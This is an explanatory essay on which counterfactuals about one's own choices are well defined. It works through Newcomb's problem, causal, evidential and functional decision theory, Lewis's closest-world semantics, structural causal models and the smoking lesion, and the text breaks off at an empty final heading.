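# Counterfactual reasoning about one's own decisions: which counterfactuals are well defined and what they are useful for

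## What it means to ask what would happen if one chose otherwise

A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some condition held, usually one that does not, such as "If I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train." Philosophers and statisticians use counterfactuals to analyse causation, blame and explanation. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, needs them because an agent compares two acts by asking what would happen if it did each of them. The agent will do only one, so the other claim is about something that never happens, and people who agree on all the facts of a situation can still disagree about whether that claim is true.

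The best-known disagreement of this kind is over Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) was the first to discuss in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind. She has already left, and the agent may now take B alone or both boxes.

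Nozick described a being whose predictions the chooser trusts almost completely, but he gave no figure such as 99%. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. This matters because, if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always writes down "both" is right 99% of the time with no skill, and B is empty for everyone. In the puzzling version, 99% of the people who take only B find the million there, and 99% of the people who take both find B empty.

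Now suppose the agent asks what would happen if she took only B, and what would happen if she took both. The answers depend on which other facts she lets change along with her act.

When she imagines choosing otherwise, she might change only her act and what it brings about. The predictor left before she began to deliberate, so the contents of B stay the same. Whether B holds a million or nothing, taking A as well gets her another $1,000, so she should take both. This reasoning follows causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should judge an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed everything the act does not affect.

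Or she might ask what she should expect to find in B if she learned which choice she had made. If she had taken only B, she should be almost certain of finding a million, and if she had taken both, she should expect B to be empty. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should judge an act by how good things probably are given that one does it, so she should take B alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares also take one box, for a different reason. They assume the predictor has built an accurate model of how the agent reasons. So when the agent imagines deciding to take only B, she should also imagine that the predictor's model reached the same decision and that B is full. Their functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts its output.

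Neal remarks that fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus, and he blames a lack of concrete detail. He thinks common sense favours taking both boxes if the predictor works from ordinary statistical patterns. Near-perfect prediction, however, would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. Agents who could not tell whether they were the simulation might then determine what goes in the box by choosing, and in that case he holds that CDT itself favours taking only B. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, instead blames writers on the subject for leaving key concepts undefined, including what it means for one decision theory to do better than another. Both have a point. Neal's simulation example shows how much can depend on how the prediction is made. But two people could accept every detail of his statistical predictor and still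 disagree about whether the counterfactual should let the contents of B vary with the choice.

### Two kinds of "if"

English has two ways of supposing something, and they come apart in a pair of sentences from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019):

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've.

Philosophers call the "didn't" sentence an indicative conditional and the "hadn't" sentence a subjunctive one, although grammatical mood is not really what separates them. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot dead can accept the indicative, even if Oswald did it. They hold the fatal shooting fixed, suppose that Oswald is innocent, and infer that someone else killed Kennedy. But if Oswald acted alone, with nobody waiting to finish the job, the subjunctive is false. Assessing it requires working out how the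 day would have gone without Oswald's act, and in that case Kennedy would not have been killed. On one influential account, the subjunctive is true if someone else kills Kennedy in the possible world most like the actual one in which Oswald does not.

Conditionals about acts can also be indicative or subjunctive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. An onlooker who learns that she took the $1 should suspect she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, with everything else unchanged, she would be $99 poorer. EDT evaluates acts with the indicative, as the onlooker does. CDT and FDT both use the subjunctive but differ on what should change along with the act.

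A speaker can say "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced." The indicative version, "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced", sounds wrong because the speaker has just ruled out that Bob danced. Similarly, an agent who has worked out that she will not do something can still say what would have happened if she had done it, but she has no natural use for the indicative.

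The word "counterfactual" is also misleading because the supposition can be true. An archaeologist can say that intensive agriculture in the Americas before Columbus would have left certain marks on the landscape, find those marks, and conclude that it existed. Someone making a choice is in a similar position, since they will perform one of the acts they ask about but do not yet know which. For that act, the answer should match what actually happens. Sjölander builds this into his models, where setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable unchanged.

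### A chooser inside the world

A further difficulty is that the agent is part of what it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He is outside the game, which is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. If f(a) is the reward for pressing button a, Alexei's problem is to find the a for which f(a) is highest. The function f has a value for every button, including the ones he will never press.

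Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, so she has no function that gives a result for each act she could take. Her choice is itself a fact about the one world there is, and that world contains a result only for the act she takes. So when she says that her act was better than the alternatives, it is unclear what she is comparing it with.

Self-knowledge makes this worse. Suppose Emmy cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. She should take the $10. But if she understands her own workings well enough to deduce that she will, then "Emmy takes the $5" contradicts something she knows, and she cannot use her picture of the world to work out what would follow from it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions and, given enough time, reasons its way into taking the $5. The problem arises whenever an agent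 can predict its own choice, whether or not the world is fundamentally deterministic.

People hardly ever know what they will do until they have finished deliberating, and until then none of their options contradicts anything they believe. This probably explains why the problem seldom troubles anyone in everyday choices, such as what to order at a restaurant. But even if Emmy doesn't yet know what she will do, she still has to work out what else to suppose along with the act. An agent who is unsure whether she will take the $1 bill can still reason, like the onlooker, that if she does, there must be something special about $1 bills today.

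### Agent and environmental counterfactuals

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of that mistake. A clever professor considers slashing the tyres of his own car. He knows that he doesn't do such things without a reason, so he infers that if he did it, it must have made sense, perhaps because he badly needed an excuse for missing an appointment. This inference doesn't help him decide. He needs to imagine himself as he is this morning, with the same car and appointments, slashing the tyres anyway and ending up with four flat tyres and a bad day.

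To ask what would happen if one chose otherwise is to consider an agent counterfactual, a supposition that the agent chooses or outputs something other than it does. An environmental counterfactual is a supposition that the world outside the agent, or what the agent observes, is different. The distinction comes from a comment on the same forum, in a thread about whether counterfactuals are circular. The commenter had also written the post about the professor, and noted that the post dealt only with agent counterfactuals.

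*Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A dinner guest has to bring one bottle of wine. The hosts will serve either chicken, which goes with white, or beef, which goes with red, but the guest has forgotten which and cannot reach them. "If they had cooked beef, my white would have been the wrong wine" is an environmental counterfactual, because it changes the dish while holding the guest's choice fixed. "If I had brought red" instead supposes a different choice with the same dish.

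Some counterfactuals start from a change in what someone learns and end in a change in what they do, such as "If the hosts had told me it was beef, I would have brought red." An agent's outcome can depend on a counterfactual of this kind, as in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who finds B empty is seeing the result of a prediction about what the agent would do in a different situation, where both boxes are full. Demski and Garrabrant also list counterfactuals about observations separately from counterfactuals about actions.

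The line between agent and environment is not always easy to draw. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences. Whether one of them should act as though it controlled both depends on whether the agent is a single body, which makes the other robot's act part of the environment, or the program they share. The predictor's model of the agent in Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty, and much of the disagreement between CDT and FDT is about where to draw this line.

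### Options, policies and decision procedures

Decision theorists split a problem like the guest's into options (red or white), states (chicken or beef) and outcomes (right wine or wrong wine). They then rank the options by expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is *on the assumption that* she chooses the option. If the guest thinks chicken is 60% likely and values the right wine at 10 and the wrong wine at 0, white scores 6 and red scores 4. CDT and EDT share this formula but interpret "on the assumption that" differently. Both interpretations give the guest the same scores, because the bottle neither affects the menu nor gives any evidence about it, but they recommend different options in Newcomb's problem.

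An option is an act that counts as available to the agent in the decision at hand. Mullen gives the example of Benny, whose right arm Mary has strapped down without his noticing. When asked to raise it, Benny forms the intention, his nerves fire and his muscles contract a little, but the arm doesn't move. Raising it seemed available to him, but it wasn't. Mullen argues that an option must be available both in fact and from the agent's own point of view, and he concludes that in a typical case an agent's options are decisions that she is certain she can make. On that standard, deciding to take box B is an option in Newcomb's problem, but taking home a million dollars is not, because that also depends on what the predictor did. One can still ask what would happen if the agent took home a million, and the question may have a clear answer, but the answer doesn't help her choose.

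A policy is a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might receive. With transparent boxes, the agent sees either B full or B empty and has two possible acts in each case, so there are four policies. The predictor considers only what a policy prescribes when the agent sees both boxes full. In their fuller formulation, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to have the agent choose among policies rather than single acts, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

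A decision procedure is the computation that turns what an agent knows and wants into an act. An act happens once, in one place, but the same procedure can run in many places, just as two calculators in different countries can both add 6288 to 1048. Supposing that the procedure gave a different output is therefore a bigger change than supposing that one's hand moved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares carefully distinguish supposing that the procedure gave a different output from supposing that one had used a different procedure.

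### Three tests

A counterfactual is well defined if its supposition is consistent in the model of the problem and that model determines a single answer. Both conditions are worth checking before an agent relies on a counterfactual, as is whether any data could bear on the answer, because the available data limit how far anyone can test it.

Whether a supposition is consistent depends on the model. "Emmy takes the $5" contradicts a model that includes Emmy's complete workings, but not one that leaves her act open. Sjölander's structural models show one way to turn the first kind of model into the second. Each variable in a structural model has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. A model of the dinner would have equations for the dish, the bottle, and whether they match. To ask what would have happened had the guest brought red, one deletes the bottle's equation, sets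 the bottle to "red" in the other equations, and recalculates. This removes the only equation that could have contradicted the supposition. Sjölander quotes Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed these models, as warning that without some underlying model of the process it is hard to tell whether a set of counterfactual judgments is even self-consistent.

Deleting an equation does not make every supposition well defined. No causal equation makes 6288 plus 1048 equal 7336, so someone who wants to suppose a different sum has no equation to delete. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their own theory needs such suppositions, since a fixed computation gives its output by logical necessity. They regard the difficulty as technical but do not fully explain how to get around it.

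A supposition can also be consistent and still have no single answer. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, another forum post, points out that "if things had been different" leaves open how they were different and with what consequences. Newcomb's problem, told as a story, gives the order of events and the predictor's record, but it doesn't settle whether the contents of box B should vary when we suppose a different choice. If we add causal equations and the rule for deleting them, the contents stay the same. If we instead use only the probabilities and the rule of conditioning on the act, the contents vary with the choice. Both methods give a definite answer (counting a probability as one), but the answers support opposite advice, so a counterfactual can be well defined and still be the wrong one to act on.

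When beef is served, the guest and everyone else at the table can see that red would have been right. Newcomb's agent can study the predictor's record beforehand and count the money in B afterwards, but the record contains no case of the same person choosing otherwise on the same occasion. CDT and EDT agree about every entry in it. An experimenter could get slightly better evidence by waiting until the predictor had left and then having a coin decide which boxes each person took. People made to take both would come out about $1,000 ahead on average, since the coin could not have influenced what was in B. A defender of FDT could accept that result, because her question is about the output of the agent's decision procedure, and a choice made by a coin is not such an output.

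## Holding the past fixed

If box B had a glass back, a friend of the agent could sit behind it and see whether it held the million. If it did, he would hope she took both boxes, because she would leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. He would hope the same if B were empty, because she would leave with $1,000 instead of nothing. She can't see into B, but she knows he would advise taking both boxes either way, and it is hard to say why she should do anything else.

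This argument allows for an accurate predictor. An agent who accepts it will reply that the predictor gave a better pair of boxes to the people who take only B, but that nothing the agent does now can change which pair is in front of her. This reply relies on one counterfactual: if the agent took only B, its contents would be the same as if she took both boxes.

Counterfactuals that hold the past fixed are also useful outside Newcomb's problem. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives the example of Pete Carroll, whose football team lost the 2015 Super Bowl after he called a pass that was intercepted. To coach better, Carroll needs to know what a run would have led to from exactly the position his team was in, because he may face a similar position again. He might also wonder what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call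 a run, but the answer, if there is one, won't make him a better coach.

### The closest world

The standard theory of what makes such a claim true uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed it at about the same time, in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Roughly, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds when C is true in all the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this with a selection function f, where f(w, A) is the set of worlds most similar to w in which A is true. The counterfactual, written A □→ C, is true at w if C is true at every world in that set.

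If A is already true at w, then f(w, A) contains only w, so supposing A changes nothing. If A is false, the answer can change when the agent describes the act in more detail. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true even though "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the closest worlds in which she strikes the match all have oxygen.

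Stalnaker assumed that there is never more than one closest world, while Lewis allowed several to be equally close. Suppose nobody tossed a coin, and the closest worlds where it is tossed include some where it lands heads and others where it lands tails. On Lewis's account, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails.

None of this determines which worlds are closest. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem took both boxes and found box B empty. In one world where she takes only B, the predictor foresaw it and B is full, which keeps the predictor's record intact. In another, the predictor still expected her to take both, and the contents of the boxes are the same as in the actual world, so B is empty. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that many people can hear a true reading of both "if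 you had taken one box, you would have got the million" and "if you had taken one box, you would have got nothing", even when the predictor is perfect.

### Why Lewis excludes backtracking

The reading on which B would have been full is a backtracking counterfactual, in which a different present implies a different past. People do talk this way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who could naturally say that if he had got up at 6am instead of 8am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm instead of midnight.

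Lewis (1979) accepted that counterfactuals are vague and that different contexts resolve the vagueness differently. For example, it can be right to say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. But Lewis held that we ordinarily resolve the vagueness so that the past does not depend on the present, except perhaps in cases of time travel, and that backtracking arguments are mistaken on this standard reading.

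Lewis then tried to say what kind of similarity would produce this result. In Stern's summary, the first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to maximize the region in which particular facts match perfectly, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations of law. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all, even when we care a great deal about those facts.

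In Newcomb's problem, these priorities favour the world where B stays empty. That world can match the actual one perfectly until just before the choice, though this requires a small violation of the laws of nature if they are deterministic. The world where B is full has to depart from the actual one before the predictor fills the boxes. It preserves the predictor's good record, but that record is not a law of nature, so preserving it matters little.

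The ranking probably does not always work. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that in many ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes, such as an egg frying, it fails to give the result that later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. According to Stern, the philosopher James Woodward objects instead that it would be more natural to define the relevant similarity in causal terms. Lewis could not do this because he wanted to use counterfactuals to explain causation.

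A decision theorist can avoid much of this dispute. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals always exclude backtracking, but allows that causal decision theorists can stipulate a conditional that excludes it. That seems right, since the agent wants good advice rather than an account of how English works.

### Gibbard and Harper's formula

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built causal decision theory on conditionals of this kind. For each act, the agent considers every possible outcome, asks how likely it is that the outcome would follow if she did the act, and weights the outcome's value by that probability:

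U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here P is the agent's degree of belief, V(O) is how much she values outcome O, and the sum runs over all outcomes. EDT instead uses P(O | A), the probability of the outcome given that she does the act.

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's credence that B is full. Since the contents don't depend on her choice, "if I took only B, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when B is full, and so is "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000". Both therefore have probability p:

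- U(only B) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- U(both) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only B, whatever p is. As the agent becomes convinced that she will take both, p may fall to 0.01, but this lowers both expected payoffs equally. EDT instead uses a probability of 0.99 that B is full for taking only B and 0.01 for taking both, which gives expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000.

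Gibbard and Harper hold the past fixed even if the predictor is infallible, in the sense that all her actual predictions are correct. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, they hold that one of these two conditionals is false: "if I took only B, she would have predicted it" and "if I took both, she would have predicted it". The false one is about the act the agent doesn't perform. The predictor's perfect record doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the choices people actually made.

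The formula gives absurd results when there is no fact about what would happen. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have probability zero. The formula then scores the bet at zero, the same as refusing it.

Lewis's version avoids this by using dependency hypotheses, which are claims about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. She weights each hypothesis K by her credence in it:

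U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

A hypothesis can specify chances instead of outcomes. For the coin, the hypothesis is that the bet would have an equal chance of losing $99 or $100, so the bet scores −$99.50. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that B is full and that B is empty, and the sums are the same as before.

The facts may not determine even the chance of a counterfactual outcome. The philosopher James Joyce says they don't settle how likely it is that a child you never have would have grown up to be a dentist. He requires only that the agent's probability fall within certain bounds, so the model may not give a single answer in such cases. Newcomb's problem is easier because the contents of box B and the agent's choice together determine what the agent gets.

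### Deleting the act's equation

Structural models reach similar verdicts without ranking worlds. Sjölander explains them with the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. Write G for the lesion, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility:

- G := f_G(ε_G)
- A := f_A(G, ε_A)
- Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)
- U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

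The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side causes the left-hand side, not the reverse. Each error term ε stands for everything else that influences the variable, such as the parents' genes in the case of the lesion.

To suppose that someone smoked, we delete the second equation and put A = 1 into the third and fourth, as with the dinner guest's bottle. This is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value and cuts its dependence on its usual causes. The lesion stays as it was because its equation does not include smoking.

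To see what difference the deletion makes, suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of those people smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer develops in 60% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

| Group | Share with the lesion | Share with cancer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
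| People who in fact smoke | 80% | 50% | −40 |
| People who in fact don't smoke | 20% | 20% | −20 |
| Everyone, if all smoked | 50% | 35% | −25 |
| Everyone, if nobody smoked | 50% | 35% | −35 |

The first two averages are E(U | A = a), the expected utility among people who do a. Smokers are 20 worse off, so an agent who follows EDT and relies on these averages won't smoke. The last two are E(U(a)), the expected utility if an intervention made everyone do a. Here smoking is better by 10, the value of the pleasure, so CDT recommends it.

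Most people find CDT's verdict sensible here, because giving up cigarettes would not remove anyone's lesion. Defenders of CDT think that turning down the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is the same mistake, since it would not put money in the box.

Interventions and closest worlds agree about simple cases, but not all cases. Stern discusses a result by the philosopher Rachael Briggs about counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. In one example, a court orders an execution, the captain signals, the signal causes two executioners to fire, and the prisoner dies. Either shot alone would have killed him.

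The claim "if the first executioner had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is true, because setting the first executioner to "fires" deletes the equation that makes him obey the captain, so he fires even without a signal. But although he did actually fire, the claim "if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is false, because without the intervention neither executioner would have fired. So an intervention that sets an act to its actual value changes no other actual value, but it can change what would follow from a further supposition. This problem does not affect Gibbard and Harper's formula in the cases above, which suppose only one act at a time.

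### Personal decision theory

Sjölander identifies an agent with one particular setting of all the error terms. Once these are given, the equations fix whether the person has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer. They also fix what her utility would be if an intervention set her act to a:

U(a, ε) = f_U(a, f_Y(G(ε), a, ε_Y), ε_U)

This counterfactual is well defined for every person and every act. It doesn't include ε_A, the error term for smoking, so one can calculate it without knowing what the person will do. Sjölander therefore says that U(a) "exists" before the act is determined. By contrast, E(U | A = a) is an average over the people who do a, so their acts must already be settled.

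This is an advantage, but it comes from the form of the equations. Someone who wrote different equations for the same story could calculate a different U(a) just as early. So being able to calculate U(a) before the act doesn't show that it is the right quantity to maximise.

Sjölander defines both EDT and CDT as maximising averages over a population. He proposes personal decision theory (PDT), on which each agent maximises her own expected counterfactual utility. He sees little sense in separating causal from evidential utility for a single agent, because an act has the same result whether she chooses it or an intervention imposes it. But his consistency rule guarantees the same result only for the act she actually performs. Given all her error terms, any other act has probability zero, so conditioning on it gives no answer, while intervening to impose it still does.

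To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow one of them, perhaps through education, and asks which would produce the highest average utility. He proves that PDT does at least as well as any other theory under two assumptions:

1. Agents have correct beliefs about the quantity their theory tells them to maximise.
2. The theory they follow affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

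Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, with a good result worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Everyone smokes under CDT, so the average is 0.6, compared with 1 under PDT, where each person does what is better for them.

The proof is short because the first assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion. Having correct beliefs under PDT means knowing exactly what each act would bring you, including whether you would get cancer. Anyone who knows that and picks the best act can't be beaten by someone who picks another. The comparison with CDT also depends on defining CDT by population averages. Gibbard and Harper's formula uses the agent's own credences, so a person who knew that smoking would suit her could already take that into account. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors have understood CDT in this way.

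### When the theory affects the prediction

In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to. The small sum is x and the large one is z, so

U := xA + z(1 − Y)

The prediction comes before the act, so no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Setting A to 1 instead of 0 therefore always adds x, and CDT and PDT both recommend taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking only one box if the predictor is accurate enough.

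But the model does have an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. If someone taught the agent a new theory, a predictor who studies her eye movements or neural activity might notice, though one who looks only at age, sex and education would not. This arrow breaks the second assumption, so the theorem about PDT no longer applies.

Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both" prediction rises if the policy-maker makes people follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains x from the extra box and loses zΔ from the less favourable predictions, so it does better when

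Δ < x/z

With the standard amounts, x/z is 0.001. If following CDT raises the chance of a "both" prediction by one percentage point, CDT's followers gain $1,000 but lose an average of $10,000. If following CDT doesn't affect the prediction, they gain $1,000.

We can't infer Δ from the predictor's record. She might be right 99% of the time because education happens to correlate with how people choose, or because she can detect how they reason. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by teaching different theories to randomly chosen people before the predictor examines them.

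A defender of CDT can accept all of this. The policy-maker acts before the prediction and may influence it, so by CDT's standard he should teach people to take one box whenever Δ exceeds 0.001. The agent facing the boxes can influence only her winnings, because the prediction has already been made. FDT doesn't separate the two choices this way, because it intervenes on the decision procedure instead of the act.

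### Causing an outcome and affecting it

So far, "what an act would bring about" has meant the difference the act would make. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that this is not really a causal idea, and that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead, but throwing it takes effort you would rather avoid.

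The window will break whatever you do, so throwing only tires you out. If a broken window has a value of 10 and the effort has a value of −1, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives 9 for throwing and 10 for doing nothing. Throwing still seems better if acts are valued for causing good results, because if you throw, your throw causes the window to break.

Gallow replies that causal decision theorists never needed the notion of causation that makes throwing look good. He distinguishes token causation, which holds between particular events such as a throw and a breakage, from causal influence, which concerns whether one thing makes a difference to another. Token causation matters for blame, so if you throw, you should pay for the window. But control depends on causal influence, and you have no control over whether this window breaks. Hedden grants that every existing version of CDT advises against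 throwing, but objects that this advice departs from CDT's guiding idea. Gallow answers that Hedden has misidentified that idea.

Another of Hedden's cases involves someone who values going for a walk for its own sake. Hedden suggests that CDT will ignore this value because the walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula includes it, because V(A and K) is the value of the act and the hypothesis together. Suppose the walk is worth 2, cake at dinner is worth 2, and there is an even chance of cake whatever the person does. Walking then scores 3 and staying at home scores 1.

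Gallow's argument is stronger than Hedden's. Gallow finds counterfactual versions of the theory in the work of all its main founders, and even Brian Skyrms, who preferred to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals, accepted such a version. Hedden's window example is still a good reason to drop the slogan that one should do whatever causes the best results.

The word "causal" is still needed to specify which counterfactuals to use. Gallow defines causal counterfactuals as those that hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that the counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's approach can fail to track causal relations. He concludes that supporters of that approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it looks or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals. Gallow's definition avoids the mismatch by starting from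 causal influence, as Sjölander does when he leaves out the arrow from the act to the prediction. The agent must then know what her choice influences before she can say what would happen if she chose otherwise.

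## Relying on conditional belief instead of counterfactuals

A causal decision theorist needs to know what her choice influences, but an evidential decision theorist needs only her beliefs about how things will go given each act. The evidential theorist could therefore go on choosing in the same way even if there were no fact about what would have happened had she chosen otherwise.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this view its standard form in *The Logic of Decision*, which first appeared in 1965. He valued an act by the formula

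V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(S and A)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, such as "B is full", V(S and A) is the value of doing A in that state, and P(S | A) is the agent's probability for the state given that she does A. This is how EDT arrives at its figures for Newcomb's problem:

- V(only B) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- V(both) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

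The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If she is equally accurate about both kinds of people, taking only B has the higher expected payoff as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

### The conditionals people use when deciding

The philosopher Keith DeRose argued in 2010 that the conditionals people use in deliberation are indicative. Someone planning a journey might think "If I take the bus, I'll be late" or "If I were to take the bus, I would be late." DeRose counts both as indicative, even though the second looks like the "hadn't" sentence about Oswald. He thinks the "were" wording is especially suited to weighing up means and ends.

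If he is right, the Oswald sentences are a poor guide to how people think about their options, but it doesn't follow that EDT is right. The clever professor can reasonably accept the indicative "If I slash my tyres, I'll have had a good reason", and he still shouldn't slash them. So someone who chooses using only indicatives has to know which of them to act on, and a defender of CDT will tell her to ignore those she accepts only because of what her act would reveal.

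### If there is no fact about the other act

Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only what she does and what she observes. On this view, it is enough for her to have options that she doesn't know, while choosing, which act she will perform, so that several acts are possible from her point of view.

One version of the view relies on material conditionals, where "if I do X, then Q" means only that the agent doesn't do X or Q is true. The agent works out what each act would guarantee and picks the act with the best guarantee. These conditionals are useless afterwards, because once she knows that she didn't do X, "if I did X, I got a million" and "if I did X, I got nothing" are both true. Conditional probabilities seem closer to what she wants, although the usual definition leaves them undefined when she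 is certain that she won't do X.

The drawback of nonrealism is a kind of relativism. What is undetermined for one person may be determined for another, so it is hard for anyone to judge whether someone else chose well. Suppose the friend behind the glass-backed box can see the million. By Jeffrey's formula, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 given the friend's beliefs, but taking only B is better by $979,000 given the agent's. A nonrealist can't say that one of them is wrong about what the other act would have paid.

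The agent would also change her decision if her friend called out what he saw, which gives her a reason not to listen. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about her final choice whether or not she hears him. If she hears him, she will take both boxes whatever he says, so she should expect $11,000. If she covers her ears, she will take only B and should expect $990,000. So she should be willing to pay several hundred thousand dollars to avoid learning what is in a box she is about to open. A defender of CDT will find this absurd, but a defender of EDT can answer that the people who listen end up poorer.

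*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a forum post, compares an agent to a passenger in a car who thinks she is driving. On this view, an agent who feels she is choosing is really learning which possible world she lives in. To solve a decision problem, one lists the possible worlds and sees how well the agent does in each. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the post allows only two worlds: one where the agent takes only box B and is rich, and one where she takes both boxes and isn't.

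A commenter pointed out that real cars have steering wheels, and that these serve a purpose. The comparison seems to be a distraction. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, there are four worlds to list, and each needs a weight. Weighting them by their probability given the act is Jeffrey's formula again.

The results also depend on when one makes the list. In one of the post's examples, taken from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter demanding $1,000 from a predictor who knows whether the rumour is true and is never wrong about what she will do. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

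Suppose she has received the letter. If she pays, she can be sure that there are no termites, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure that there are termites, so she loses $1,000,000. By Jeffrey's formula, she should pay. The post instead lists the possible worlds as they stand before any letter arrives. Let p be the chance of termites. A person who would refuse loses $1,000,000p on average. A person who would pay loses $1,000(1 − p) more, because being willing to pay doesn't change the chance of termites, so refusing is better. Both calculations rely on conditional belief, but they disagree because only the first takes the letter into account.

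### When an act is only a symptom

According to the same post, it makes no difference in the smoking lesion problem whether a lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer or one of the two causes the other. Critics of EDT object to precisely this claim.

Many defenders of EDT agree that the agent should smoke, and argue that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes the best-known argument of this kind, Ellery Eells's 1982 "tickle defence". Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or tickle, which they can feel. Once an agent knows whether she has the craving, her decision to smoke gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

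In the earlier population, for example, 60% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it get cancer. Suppose that everyone with the lesion has the craving and nobody else does. Someone with the craving then has a 60% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores −50 and abstaining −60. For someone without the craving, smoking scores 0 and abstaining −10. Smoking scores 10 higher in both cases, which agrees with CDT's recommendation.

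The defence works only if the agent can detect whatever links the lesion to her choice. Vassend mentions a related proposal by Jeffrey, on which an agent conditions on having already decided on an option. Many supporters of EDT don't want this kind of defence to succeed in Newcomb's problem, because they think taking only B is correct. But it might succeed there too. If the predictor relied entirely on a feeling the agent can notice, then once she has noticed it, her choice is no further evidence about the contents of B, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

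### Can a chooser predict her own choice?

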